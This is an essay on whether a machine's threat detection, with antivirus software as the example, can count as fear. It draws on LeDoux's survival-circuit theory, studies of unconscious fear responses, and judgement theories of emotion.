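# Whether threat detection in a machine is an emotion

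## What a threat detector does and what an emotion is supposed to be

Antivirus software finds malicious code on a computer and stops it from running. It sorts files into dangerous and harmless, scores the doubtful ones by how suspicious they look, and acts on the result in milliseconds, usually before the user notices anything. A rabbit does something similar when it sees a moving shadow at the edge of a field, treats it as a hawk, and runs. Most people would call the rabbit afraid, but hardly anyone would say that of the software.

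It is hard to say what justifies the difference. Both systems detect danger and respond quickly, and both sometimes raise false alarms or miss real threats. If fear is just the detection of danger plus a protective response, then the software has it. If fear requires something more, theorists of emotion have proposed several competing accounts of what that is. The dispute is therefore over the word "emotion". "Threat detection" has an undisputed meaning, which is sorting inputs as dangerous or not, whether or not the system feels anything. A classifier is a procedure that assigns inputs to categories, by fixed rules or by weights learned from examples, and an antivirus program is a collection of classifiers with some actions attached.

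### One file, step by step

When a user clicks on an email attachment, antivirus software keeps the file closed until it has finished scanning it, according to a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with Sandia National Laboratories for operators of industrial control systems. The 2013 edition of NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* recommends that the software scan each file when the user downloads, opens or runs it. If the attachment is a compressed archive, the software unpacks it before scanning, along with any smaller archive inside.

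The program first compares the file's contents with a database of signatures, which are short pieces of code that the vendor has identified as characteristic of known viruses. A match is enough for the program to classify the file as malware. This method is excellent against malware the vendor has already seen but poor against new malware, because the database has no signature for it yet.

If no signature matches, the program applies heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what malicious code tends to do. It checks the file for actions that ordinary programs rarely take, such as writing to another program's file or deleting the contents of the hard drive. It computes a weight from what it finds and labels the file malicious if the weight exceeds a threshold. It may also run the file inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and record what the file does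 there. The 2005 edition of NIST's malware guide describes this technique.

If the attachment passes all these checks and opens, the program keeps monitoring behaviour and can still raise the alarm at an attempt to format a disk or to open a network port through which other computers could connect. When any check comes back positive, the program tries to disinfect the file by removing the malicious code. If that fails, it deletes the file or moves it to quarantine, an isolated area where the file cannot infect anything else and from which an administrator can release it if it turns out to be harmless. The simplest version of such a program then checks the next file against the same database and threshold.

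Commercial products still combine these methods, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025), but most vendors keep how they work secret, so outsiders see only the input file and the resulting label.

Administrators test their antivirus software with the EICAR file, a small, harmless program that prints a line identifying itself as a test. The file matches a pattern that the software looks for, so the software treats it as a virus. The rabbit may also run from a toy kite, so reacting to something harmless does not by itself distinguish the software from the rabbit.

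### How suspicious is suspicious enough

The methods differ considerably in how often they flag harmless files. *Finding and Solving Contradictions of False Positives in Virus Scanning* (2013) rates the chance of a false alarm as nil to extremely low for specific signatures and medium to high for behaviour monitoring. Detecting new malware therefore involves uncertainty, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the program acts.

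Let p be the probability that a file is malicious. Letting the file through costs nothing if it is harmless, and costs M, the cost of a miss, if it is malicious. The expected cost of letting it through is therefore p × M. Blocking costs nothing if the file is malicious, and costs F, the cost of a false alarm, if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × F. The program keeps its expected costs lowest if it flags the file whenever

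p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss counts as a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm as a loss of 10, the program should block any file whose probability of being malicious is above 10/1,010, or just under 1%. For a file with a 3% chance of being malicious, the expected loss is 30 if the program lets it through and 9.7 if it blocks it. The program therefore blocks the file, even though 97 out of 100 such files are harmless.

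The same arithmetic applies to animals. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, a short paper in evolutionary medicine, considers someone who hears a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run when there is a lion means losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion exceeds the calories used by running divided by the calories lost to a lion, here 100/10,000, or 1%. The formula differs slightly from the antivirus rule because the runner uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, while the antivirus rule includes no loss for a correct alarm. The difference is negligible when the two losses are this unequal. If they were equal, the program would flag a file at 50%, but the runner would have no reason to run at any probability, since running would use as many calories as it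 could save.

Nesse concludes that 99% of the responses in his example will be false alarms and that this is normal. Strictly, the figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, since louder and clearer ones will more often be lions. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, a page on his website, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations, which showed false alarms vastly outnumbering responses to real danger when defences use few resources.

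Actual antivirus products are often less sensitive than this. NIST noted in 2005 that most come with heuristics set to a moderate or low level, because false alarms are a nuisance to users and support staff, though these settings miss more threats. In terms of the rule, the vendor has given false alarms more weight. Raising that weight, F, from 10 to 500 raises the threshold from about 1% to 33%. An administrator can change the program's sensitivity.

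The smoke detector principle explains why defences that do little harm go off too easily when the dangers they guard against are serious. Nesse applies it to anxiety and also to cough, vomiting, diarrhoea and inflammation, and *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* applies it to pain and fatigue. It explains fear, fever and household smoke alarms equally well, so it gives no support to reading a jumpy detector as an anxious one. Since a cough can have a low threshold without being an emotion, a low threshold cannot be what makes something an emotion. A high threshold does not rule emotion out either, because an animal that is slow to take fright may still be very frightened when it runs.

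### From detecting a threat to fearing it

Some biologists would resist a sharp line between detectors and emotions. Nettle and Bateson (2012) propose treating emotions as detectors, mechanisms that identify when a certain kind of situation holds and then produce the cognitive, physiological and motivational changes that are useful in it. An antivirus program does the first part, but its response is only to move a file and notify the user. On this account, the program might differ from the rabbit only in how much changes after a threat is detected. Theories of emotion disagree about whether that would be a difference of degree or of kind.

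Better prediction would not obviously turn threat detection into an emotion. *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, a chapter that models suffering in terms of agents trained by reward, defines a threat as the prediction of a sufficiently probable and sufficiently large loss of future reward. This definition is more demanding than the antivirus rule. For example, one gamble might offer an even chance of 10 pieces of chocolate or nothing, while another offers a 50% chance of 11 pieces, a 49% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of losing 50 pieces. Both are worth 5 pieces on average, so a rule that only compares averages treats them alike, but only the second contains a threat. A detector could tell them apart by computing the full distribution of outcomes.

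The same chapter cites Aristotle, who defined fear as "a pain or disturbance" that arises from a mental picture of some future evil. The chapter equates threat with the picture, not the disturbance. More computation gives a sharper picture, but it is not clear that it gives any disturbance. The chapter's own example is a very intelligent thermostat that reads the weather forecast, works out that the heating will fail tomorrow night, and so suffers already, "at least in the computational sense". That qualification leaves open whether the thermostat suffers in any further sense.

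### The parts of an emotion

According to the article on emotion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists mostly agree on the typical characteristics of emotions but disagree on their nature. These characteristics can be seen in a walker who meets a growling dog. She takes the dog to be a danger to her, which is an appraisal, an evaluation of a situation by its bearing on one's own goals or needs. Her heart speeds up, which is the bodily change. She is ready to back away, even if she stands still, and this readiness is an action tendency. Her face shows alarm, which is the expression. There is also something it is like for her to be in this state, which is the feeling.

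An affective state is any state that evaluates things as good or bad for the system in it. Emotions, moods, pains and pleasures are all affective states. Valence is the positive or negative character of such a state, so fear has negative valence and joy has positive valence. A feeling, as the term is used here, is the conscious experience of an affective state. Usage in the literature is looser, and *Emotion Components and Understanding in Humans and Machines* remarks that psychologists do not define feelings very well.

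That chapter divides emotion into six components and discusses which of them could have "functional equivalents" in a machine. Candidates are easy to find in the antivirus program. The heuristic weight looks a little like an appraisal, quarantine looks like an action, and the warning message looks like an expression. A full manual scan can take up nearly all of the processor's time, which might loosely be called arousal. Only feeling has no candidate. But the ease of finding these matches is a reason to distrust them, because almost any device with a sensor and an alarm would do nearly as well.

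The list is also too strict for human emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that regret has no typical facial expression. Sadness may involve no strong motive to act, and a person may have an unconscious fear of failing in life. If these are emotions, an emotion can lack one of the usual components, and we need a theory to decide which components, if any, every emotion must have.

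Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, distinguish two kinds of definition. A descriptive definition records how people use the word, and theirs for English treats conscious experience as the central feature of emotion and valence as always present. A prescriptive definition specifies what a particular scientific theory is about. Prescriptive definitions differ on which organisms have emotions. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers, which are things an animal will learn to work for or to avoid. This excludes a single-celled organism that swims towards food by reflex. A broader definition that requires only a few basic properties may include the fruit fly.

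Paul and Mendl defend "it depends on the definition" as a conclusion, though they concede that it can sound empty. They argue that each definition isolates a real layer of human emotion, so we can learn something by asking which species have which layer. This seems right for animals, and it carries over to programs, but they also warn that a prescriptive definition can drift too far from the human phenomenon that prompted the question. For example, if we defined fear as any state that leads to quarantine, an antivirus program would be afraid, but calling it afraid would teach us nothing about it.

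### Two meanings of "functional"

Much of the argument about machines depends on the meaning of the word "functional", which has two uses that are easy to confuse. In the first use, a thing is functional if it does a certain job. An antivirus program has the function of detecting threats because its makers built it to detect them and it does. This describes the program's purpose and how well it works, but not what goes on inside it.

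In the second use, a functional state is an internal state identified by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of or how it feels. Fear, on this approach, is whatever state results from signs of danger and then produces the racing heart, the narrowed attention, the urge to escape and the greater wariness afterwards. The antivirus program has functional states in this sense. "Flagged" is one, because a weight above the threshold causes it and it causes the program to move the file to quarantine. But performing the function of detecting threats does not show that the program has the functional state of fear, because fear's causal role includes far more than threat detection requires. Someone who thinks that the program has functional fear needs to identify a state inside it that fills enough of that role, and to say how much is enough.

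### Five answers

Scarantino's *Introduction to Volume I* presents a guide to emotion theory with 62 chapters by 101 theorists. But five positions cover most of what is relevant to the antivirus program, and a hybrid theory can combine them.

One view is that fear must be felt, so a system that detects threats without conscious experience is not afraid. A leading defender of this view, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, distinguishes the brain's detection of threats from fear itself. Others hold that fear is a judgement that something endangers what one cares about. A third group, mostly biologists, treats emotions as internal states with measurable properties, such as outlasting the event that triggered them. Experimenters can look for these properties without settling whether the animal feels anything. Others think emotion depends on how a whole system is organised, particularly on whether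 an alarm in one part can interrupt and redirect the rest. Some also argue that a system can be afraid only if it has something of its own to lose.

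## The view that fear must be felt

The best-known case for reserving the word "fear" for a feeling comes from LeDoux, whose work many people took to show where fear is located in the brain. He spent decades tracing how rats learn to respond to danger. In the standard experiment, a researcher plays a tone and gives the rat a mild electric shock. The rat soon freezes when it hears the tone alone, and its heart rate, breathing and stress hormones change.

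*Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) explains how a rat learns to freeze at a tone that has been paired with a shock. Signals from the tone and the shock meet in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Before training, the tone barely excites the neurons there, while the shock excites them strongly. When the two signals arrive together, the connections that carry the tone's signal grow stronger. Afterwards the tone alone sets off activity that spreads through the amygdala and out to the parts of the brain that control freezing and the heart. Cells and connections are enough to explain why the rat freezes, with "no need for conscious feelings of fear to intervene". An antivirus program acquires a new signature by a much simpler process, which can also be explained without mentioning feelings.

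### Why LeDoux gave up the phrase "fear system"

For years LeDoux and his colleagues called this procedure "fear conditioning" and the circuit "the fear system". He now considers the term "fear system" a mistake, because most people assume that a fear system produces feelings of fear.

The confusion dates back at least to the behaviourists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century and confined it to observable events. They kept using the word "fear", but many of them meant only the relation between a threatening stimulus and a defensive response. LeDoux asked several researchers from that tradition what they had meant, and the four who replied all denied that they had meant a conscious feeling. Yet O. Hobart Mowrer, a leading figure in the same field, had written that consciously experienced fear must always be present as the cause of the behaviour. Outsiders could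 not tell which kind of fear a paper was about. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, recalls that the "amygdala fear centre" appeared in songs, self-help books and even essential oils. People introduced him at lectures as the person who discovered how feelings of fear arise from the amygdala, although he had argued that they do not.

LeDoux proposes using "fear" only for the feeling of being afraid. He renames fear conditioning "threat conditioning" and calls the circuit involved a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and starts defensive responses without needing consciousness. On this account, a person who meets a bear may both freeze and feel afraid, but the feeling does not cause the freezing. The sight of the bear causes both, the freezing through the amygdala and the feeling through the cortex, the brain's outer layer. LeDoux accepts that conscious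 fear can influence some of what people do, but denies that it causes the quick defensive reactions that researchers usually measure.

He compares fear to soup. Salt, garlic, carrots and chicken are not soup ingredients by nature, but a cook can make soup from them, and no single one is essential. The ingredients of fear include activity in a survival circuit, arousal, signals from the body, memories and thoughts, none of which is an emotion by itself. The comparison also helps explain how people can fear such different things. Someone stranded on a mountain may fear freezing to death, which involves the circuits that regulate temperature, and someone else may fear failing an exam or leading a meaningless life. If these are all fear, activity in the brain's system for escaping predators is neither sufficient nor necessary for fear.

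### The bacterium

A bacterium has no neurons, yet it moves towards useful molecules and tumbles away from harmful ones. Protozoa, also single-celled, can even learn about things that matter to their survival. LeDoux sees no reason to say that a bacterium tumbles out of fear. Any movement changes which chemicals a cell is near, and moving away from harmful ones helps it stay alive. All organisms have to defend themselves, and how they do so depends on their bodies. Some mammals run from danger, while others swim or fly. LeDoux concludes that fear, unlike danger, is not universal.

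He means that the need for defence has persisted since life began, while the ways of meeting it have changed with each kind of body, not that a rat inherited its freezing from microbes. He also quotes the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who remarked early in the twentieth century that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would at once credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire. We seem to attribute feelings to animals partly because of their size and familiarity, which are poor guides to whether they have feelings.

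If bacteria feel nothing, then detecting a threat and moving away from it is not enough for fear. This doesn't show that the rat's far more complicated circuit also works without feeling, since feeling could have appeared somewhere between bacteria and rats. To answer that objection, LeDoux needs evidence from a species that can report what it feels.

### Responding to a threat without seeing it

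One way to get such evidence is masking, in which psychologists flash a picture on a screen and replace it with another so quickly that the viewer reports seeing only the second. The first picture might be a face that the viewer has learned to associate with a shock. LeDoux and Brown (2017) write in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* that the viewer's amygdala and body still respond to such a picture, although the viewer denies having seen it. Viewers also report no fear, even when the experimenter tells them to examine what they are feeling.

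People can apparently learn about threats in this way too. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that participants took only a few trials to acquire a conditioned response to pictures they could not consciously see. The response faded quickly once the unpleasant stimulus stopped, whereas conscious learning took longer.

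These experiments separate the body's response from awareness of the threat if the viewers really were unaware, which is hard to establish because a viewer who half-glimpsed a face may answer "no" when asked whether she saw one. *In the Blink of an Eye*, a review of the subject, reports a criticism by the psychologists Lovibond and Shanks that almost every study of consciousness in conditioning used methods likely to underestimate awareness. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, found no sign that the visual cortex treated unseen conditioned faces differently from others. It also notes a proposal that the amygdala responses in some masking studies depend on traces of awareness, though its own results do not rule out cruder processing below the cortex.

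Even if the viewers saw nothing, it does not follow that the amygdala never produces feeling. A masked picture is a weak stimulus, and the same circuit might produce a great deal of feeling when a real attacker excites it strongly.

Not knowing what one has seen is also different from feeling nothing. In the 1970s LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. According to *Redefining Fear*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a lecture by LeDoux, these patients could say whether a stimulus was positive or negative without being able to identify it. LeDoux takes this to show that the brain can process valence without awareness of the stimulus. But the patients may have been reporting a feeling whose cause they did not know. It is therefore important to his case that the viewers in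 the masking experiments reported no feeling, because being unaware of the picture would not rule one out.

In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance when made to guess what is there. LeDoux and Brown report that threats in the blind area activate these patients' amygdalas and produce bodily responses, though the patients deny seeing anything and report no fear. A network that includes the prefrontal and parietal cortex becomes active when a stimulus falls in the area they can see, but not when it falls in the blind area.

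Some philosophers think blindsight is very poor conscious vision. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, judges that most researchers still regard it as unconscious and have good arguments for doing so. If they are right, a threat can reach the amygdala and affect the body without any reported fear. But a patient who does not know that a threat is present has no reason to think she is in danger, so we cannot tell from this result whether what she lacks is the cortical experience of fear or just the information that would normally trigger it.

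### Panic without an amygdala

Brain damage can also separate the body's response to a threat from knowledge about it. LeDoux describes patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, who do not remember being conditioned to associate a signal with a shock but whose bodies still respond to the signal. Patients with damage to the amygdala remember that the shock followed the signal, but their bodies do not respond to it.

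The best-known of the amygdala patients is a woman whom researchers call SM. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, damaged her amygdala, and ordinary triggers such as spiders do not frighten her. According to Science Friday's *What Scared the Fearless Woman?*, a team led by the neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein had SM and two other patients with the disease breathe a gas mixture containing carbon dioxide. The gas makes the body's fluids more acidic and creates a feeling of suffocation. All three patients showed signs of fear and panic, and for SM it was the first scare of her adult life.

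Healthy people react to carbon dioxide too. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave 64 healthy volunteers mixtures containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. The more carbon dioxide the volunteers breathed, the worse they felt, and what they described matched the psychiatric definition of panic. The patients received the strongest mixture, 35%.

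Feinstein found that people without a working amygdala can panic, so fear does not require one. LeDoux says this should surprise only those who thought the amygdala produced feelings of fear. The British Psychological Society asks whether the patients felt fear as other people do, but points out that SM, one of them, talks about fear appropriately and recognises it in others, so she probably understands the word.

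The result does not show that the cortex produces the feeling. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* mentions a proposed network for the response to carbon dioxide that includes the locus coeruleus, the hypothalamus and the midbrain raphe, all below the cortex. One of these may have produced the patients' panic instead.

SM's calm around spiders is hard to explain on LeDoux's view. If the cortex assembles fear from the knowledge that one is in danger, SM, who presumably knows that some things are dangerous, should be able to fear them. LeDoux and Brown can reply that the amygdala supplies several of fear's usual ingredients, and they predict that damage to it should mute fear without eliminating it. But nothing in the outside world had frightened SM since childhood, which is a greater loss than their prediction suggests.

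### How the cortex could produce a feeling

LeDoux's account of what fear is rests on a theory of consciousness. Suppose a walker nearly steps on a snake, and her visual cortex forms a representation of it. First-order theories hold that roughly this kind of processing is enough for her to see the snake consciously. Under higher-order theories, her brain must also represent that representation. Without this second representation, she might jump back from the snake but would not experience seeing it.

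LeDoux and Brown build an account of fear from this idea. The walker's brain combines the sight of the snake with her stored knowledge of snakes. It does this in working memory, the short-term store that people use for thinking. She is not yet aware of the snake. When her brain represents this combined state, she becomes aware that something dangerous is near. If the representation also draws on her memories of who she is, she becomes aware that she herself is in danger.

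A person who is aware of a threat in this way may still not be afraid, because she could be aware of a pencil in the same way. The difference comes from the defensive survival circuit, which arouses the brain, speeds up the heart and redirects attention. When the cortex represents these effects as well, the person feels afraid. LeDoux and Brown summarise the role of the self as "no you, no emotion". They suggest that a friend's suffering upsets us because we treat the friend as part of ourselves.

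This seems to conflict with LeDoux's claim that some fears involve no survival circuit. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a discussion among six researchers, he answers that memory can fill in what is missing. Over a lifetime, each person builds up a schema of associated memories about fear, and a threat can activate all of it even if the body stays calm. The brain then simulates the racing heart. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because fear without a bodily response no longer counts against it.

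In support of the higher-order theory, LeDoux and Brown cite a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. If these people have little or no first-order representation of what they seem to see, something else must determine what the experience is like. Birch thinks a long-standing objection to the theory still stands. Someone might perceive a blue sky while her higher-order state represents her as perceiving a red one. If she experiences blue, the higher-order state seems to have no effect on her experience. If she experiences red, the higher-order state determines what she experiences, but people can distinguish around a million colours and have concepts for only a tiny fraction of them.

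*Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports another worry, that such theories would deny consciousness to many animals, perhaps all. LeDoux, however, thinks some animals probably have conscious experiences, but that non-verbal behaviour cannot prove it, because humans can do so much without awareness. He also writes that human infants can react emotionally long before they can feel emotion. Anyone who finds it obvious that a screaming newborn feels something will count this against the theory.

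### Barrett's emotion concepts

*Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* places LeDoux among theorists who accept that humans and other animals share circuits for responding to threats but deny that any such circuit alone can produce an emotional experience. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further and denies that fear has a hard-wired circuit at all.

In the Scientific American discussion, Barrett describes the brain as always predicting what the body is about to do and what it will sense as a result. The brain makes these predictions by comparing the present with similar past situations. A set of similar situations forms a category, and Barrett calls the brain's representation of a category a concept. An instance of fear therefore requires a concept, which the brain assembles at that moment and which need not be a word or a definition. Instances of fear belong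 together because they serve a similar purpose, usually protection, and they may have little else in common. People facing a threat may run, but they sometimes laugh or fall asleep.

LeDoux agrees with Barrett that the brain constructs fear in the moment, but he holds that innate defensive circuits help shape it. Her requirement that fear involve a concept is less restrictive in that it does not by itself limit fear to humans, since she writes of animal brains constructing instances of fear.

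Some of an antivirus program's categories resemble Barrett's a little, because its heuristics can group files by what they do, even if they share no code. But Barrett's concept of fear includes a prediction about the state of the animal's own body and how that state will change. When the program labels an attachment malicious, it classifies the file without predicting anything about its own state.

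### Scarantino and Panksepp reply

Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, accepts most of LeDoux's neuroscience. He agrees that one set of circuits organises defence and another produces the feeling, and he finds higher-order theories of consciousness attractive. But he uses the word "fear" for the defensive state, whereas LeDoux uses it for the feeling. Scarantino defines basic fear as an evolved motive state that prioritises avoiding danger over other actions but leaves flexible how the danger is avoided. A person or animal in this state may or may not feel it.

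LeDoux defends his terminology partly by appealing to ordinary usage, in which fear is a feeling. Scarantino answers that ordinary usage is mixed. When people say that a man shot a bear because he was afraid, they treat fear as a cause of behaviour. Science can also revise ordinary categories, as astronomers did when they stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Finally, many emotion researchers already distinguish emotions from feelings. If they read that fear depends on the cortex, they may wrongly conclude that the system for avoiding danger also depends on it.

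That last point is fair, but the opposite misunderstanding seems more common outside the field. LeDoux describes a paper that compared the circuits that make flies freeze to "fear" circuits in mammals, which invited journalists to conclude that flies have feelings like ours. A headline about fear in a computer program would probably mislead readers in the same way.

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, disagreed with LeDoux about more than terminology. As LeDoux and Brown present his view, circuits below the cortex produce raw feelings of fear in all mammals, and the cortex only lets some of them reflect on what they already feel. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* sides with Panksepp, arguing that LeDoux and Brown "go too far" in requiring an abstract representation of the self, given decades of evidence that emotional circuits are similar across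 mammals. An animal that avoids an object may need only an implicit sense of itself in relation to that object.

LeDoux and Brown reply that similar circuits do not imply similar feelings if the circuits can operate in humans without any reported feeling. Birch makes the same argument using the example of digestion. If a process happens unconsciously in humans, we normally assume that it does in other animals too. Panksepp's defenders can say that humans also have the raw feeling but sometimes cannot report it. LeDoux and Brown find it hard to imagine an experience that the person is unaware of, and they doubt that anyone could test for one. The human experiments cannot settle this because they rely on reports, and the two sides disagree about whether a feeling has to be reportable.

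### How much of the dispute is about words

LeDoux and Scarantino agree that a defensive circuit can work without producing any feeling, but Panksepp disagrees. The dispute between LeDoux and Panksepp is about which parts of the brain produce experience, so it would remain even if all three stopped using the word "fear".

Much of the disagreement between LeDoux and Scarantino is about what a theory of emotion should mainly explain. Scarantino thinks it should explain behaviour and LeDoux thinks it should explain feelings, but there is room for both projects. Ralph Adolphs, another contributor to the Scientific American discussion, sets feeling aside so that he can study fear in animals. LeDoux and Scarantino also disagree about a factual question, which experiments could in principle settle. When a threat activates a survival circuit, the whole body changes. Scarantino believes that the resulting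 state drives behaviour, while LeDoux suspects that it may be no more than the sum of the separate responses.

The choice of words also has practical effects. Researchers often test anxiety treatments by observing whether animals become less defensive. LeDoux thinks this is one reason the treatments do not work better, since a drug can quiet the defensive circuit without relieving the patient's anxiety. If Panksepp was right, quieting the circuit should reduce the feeling too.

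### What an unfelt fear would matter

One common view in ethics is that only what a being feels can make its life go better or worse. Suppose a machine had a state that did everything fear does in an animal but was not felt. This view implies that triggering the state, however often, would not harm the machine, so we would have no duty to the machine to avoid triggering it.

The conclusion does not depend on LeDoux's choice of words, since someone who follows Scarantino and calls the machine's state "fear" can still hold that unfelt fear is harmless. The conclusion also applies only to that state. A person whose body responds to a face she did not consciously see is still a being with feelings, and so would be a machine that had unfelt fear but felt something else.

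A rival view ties welfare to desires or goals. On this view, a woman who wants her children to be safe is worse off if they are in danger, even if she never finds out. If an unmet desire can make someone worse off without affecting how she feels, then perhaps a system with desires but no feelings could also be better or worse off. An unfelt fear would then be evidence that something threatens what the system wants, and we might have a reason to remove the threat.

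The example is less persuasive than it looks because the woman is conscious, and we may care about her unfelt loss only because she can feel. Defenders of the view must also explain what a desire is. If any tendency towards an outcome counts, then a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a desire, and we wrong it by letting the room cool. A defender can require more, such as lasting goals that a system represents to itself, weighs against one another and plans around. A machine could have these without feelings, so the two views would give different answers for some machines.

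We may have to act before anyone knows whether an animal or a machine feels anything. Birch thinks the evidence that fish are conscious is strong enough to include them in animal welfare laws, though he is not certain that they are. The same reasoning could apply to machines if there were similar evidence about them.

### The antivirus program

In LeDoux's view, an antivirus program is not afraid. Like a bacterium, it detects something harmful and responds, and no step requires a feeling. Even the term "defensive survival circuit" would fit only loosely, because such circuits keep an organism alive, while the program protects a user's files.

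The program also lacks most of what LeDoux and Brown think the feeling needs. Its heuristic weight describes the attachment rather than the program, which has no memories from which to form a picture of itself and never represents itself as being in danger. LeDoux and Brown require a higher-order representation that draws on working memory and, for fear, on a self. A log of flagged files would not meet that requirement, even though it represents what the program did earlier. Programmers could add more elaborate versions of both working memory and a self. But a review of LeDoux's later book *The Four Realms of Existence* asks why re-representing one's own mental contents should amount to anything more than another kind of cognition, and the same doubt would apply to the upgraded program.

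The other theorists would not call this program afraid either. Panksepp attributed feeling to mammalian brain circuits, which the program lacks. Scarantino does not require feeling, but he describes basic fear as an evolved state that leads to flexible action, and the program runs through the same few responses whenever a check is positive.

The program's makers could easily change its warning message to "I am frightened". LeDoux treats verbal report as the best evidence of consciousness in humans, but he trusts it partly because they all have the same basic kind of brain. The program's message would be evidence only of what a programmer had typed.

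## The view that fear is a judgement of danger

If fear is a judgement rather than a feeling, a machine could be afraid without being conscious. Judgement theories hold that fearing something means judging that it threatens something one values. The Stoics, philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome, thought fear was a judgement that something bad lies ahead. They believed that only a person's own vice is truly bad, so they considered this judgement mistaken and thought that correcting it should remove the fear.

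The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a modern version of this view. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) quotes her account of anger, in which an angry person must believe that someone has damaged her or someone close to her, that the damage is serious and was done willingly, and that it would be right to punish the culprit. If she learns that the damage was an accident, her anger should fade or change. Nussbaum gives bodily changes much less weight. She says her own grief would still have been grief if her pulse had never risen above sixty.

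A similar list for fear might contain four beliefs: that something may happen, that it would be seriously bad, that it would be bad for me or for something I value, and that I may be unable to prevent it. This view explains why facts can end a fear. A walker who hears a dog growl and then notices a fence between them usually stops being afraid, because she no longer believes the dog can reach her. The view also explains how fear of a dog differs from fear of an exam, even if both make the heart race.

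### Anger without the feeling

Many people think machines cannot have emotions because machines do not feel. Vaidya calls this the naïve argument:

1. Anything that has emotions must be able to feel.
2. Machines cannot feel.
3. Therefore, machines cannot have emotions.

Vaidya disputes the first premise. He imagines a man, Carlos, who is angry because someone has harmed him. Carlos has practised breathing exercises for years and uses them to calm himself until he feels almost nothing. He still holds in mind the judgement that the other person harmed him, and may act on it later. Vaidya concludes that Carlos is still angry, and therefore that neither the feeling nor the bodily change is essential to anger.

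One objection is that Carlos has moved through a series of milder angers rather than keeping the same one. Vaidya replies that this would produce far too many kinds of anger, with a new one for every small drop in heart rate, even when Carlos cannot notice any difference. This is a good reply to anyone who ties each kind of anger to an exact bodily state, but not to someone who thinks that some angry feeling must remain, however faint. Vaidya accepts that a person can be angry while feeling nothing, but that is the point in dispute. We could equally say that Carlos has stopped being angry but still believes that someone harmed him. People often believe for decades that someone wronged them without being angry the whole time.

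The example also does not refute the premise, which requires an ability to feel. Carlos has that ability even while he suppresses the feeling, so his case does not show that something that has never felt anything could be angry.

Vaidya thinks machines could have anger but not rage, and sympathy but not compassion, because he ties rage and compassion essentially to a feeling. He limits this conclusion to machines with artificial general intelligence, the ability to perform well across many domains. He links general intelligence to access consciousness, which a system has if it can use information in reasoning, speech and action, whether or not it experiences anything. However, the argument he cites for this link concludes only that machines need general intelligence to have access consciousness. He needs the converse, that machines with general intelligence have access consciousness. Either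 way, his claim does not cover an antivirus program, which does only one job.

### Afraid of flying, calm around bombs

A passenger may accept that flying is very safe and still be terrified on every flight. If her fear is a judgement, she seems to judge the plane both dangerous and safe. Vaidya discusses a similar case, in which a person on a bridge fears falling although they know the bridge is sound. He answers that if the person judges there is nothing to fear, they have the feelings that usually go with fear but not fear itself. Feelings can linger after a judgement has changed.

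This seems right about the walker whose heart keeps pounding for a minute after she sees the fence. It is less convincing about a passenger who has accepted the statistics for twenty years and still takes the train to avoid flying. A defender could say instead that she holds two contradictory judgements. But people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs usually give one up, and she can notice hers and stay just as frightened. Some philosophers therefore compare fear to perception. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight, and a plane may likewise seem dangerous to someone who believes it is safe. This fits the passenger, but it replaces the judgement theory with a different one.

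Bomb disposal presents the opposite problem, since an expert may judge that a device could kill her and yet not be afraid. Perhaps she trusts her training so much that she does not believe she could fail, in which case she lacks one of the four beliefs. That won't be true of every expert, since some have seen colleagues die. A defender can also treat her like Carlos and say that she is afraid but has mastered the feeling. If he also accepts Vaidya's answer about the bridge, he must conclude that the calm expert is afraid and the terrified passenger is not, which is the reverse of what most people would say.

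The expert is also the closest human counterpart to a machine that judges danger without any feeling or urge to escape. If she is not afraid, a machine with only her judgement would not be afraid either.

### Whether "malicious" is a judgement

If the theory is correct, though, the antivirus program would be afraid when it made the right kind of judgement. Vaidya suggests a low standard for judgement in general. He says a self-driving car makes a "judgment" about whether to brake, because it can brake or not. He resists more demanding standards, such as having a concept of truth, because they would imply that young children and animals make no judgements. By Vaidya's standard, the antivirus program judges every file it scans.

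Fear requires a judgement about a threat to something one values. Someone who judges that a parcel contains a bomb knows what explosions do to people, including her. She can infer that she should leave, that others should leave too, and that the sender probably meant harm. If she learns that the parcel contains a clock, she gives up all these conclusions. When an antivirus program labels a file "malicious", it only disinfects, deletes or quarantines the file and notifies the user. If a programmer replaced "malicious" with "category 7" throughout the code, the program would still quarantine the same files.

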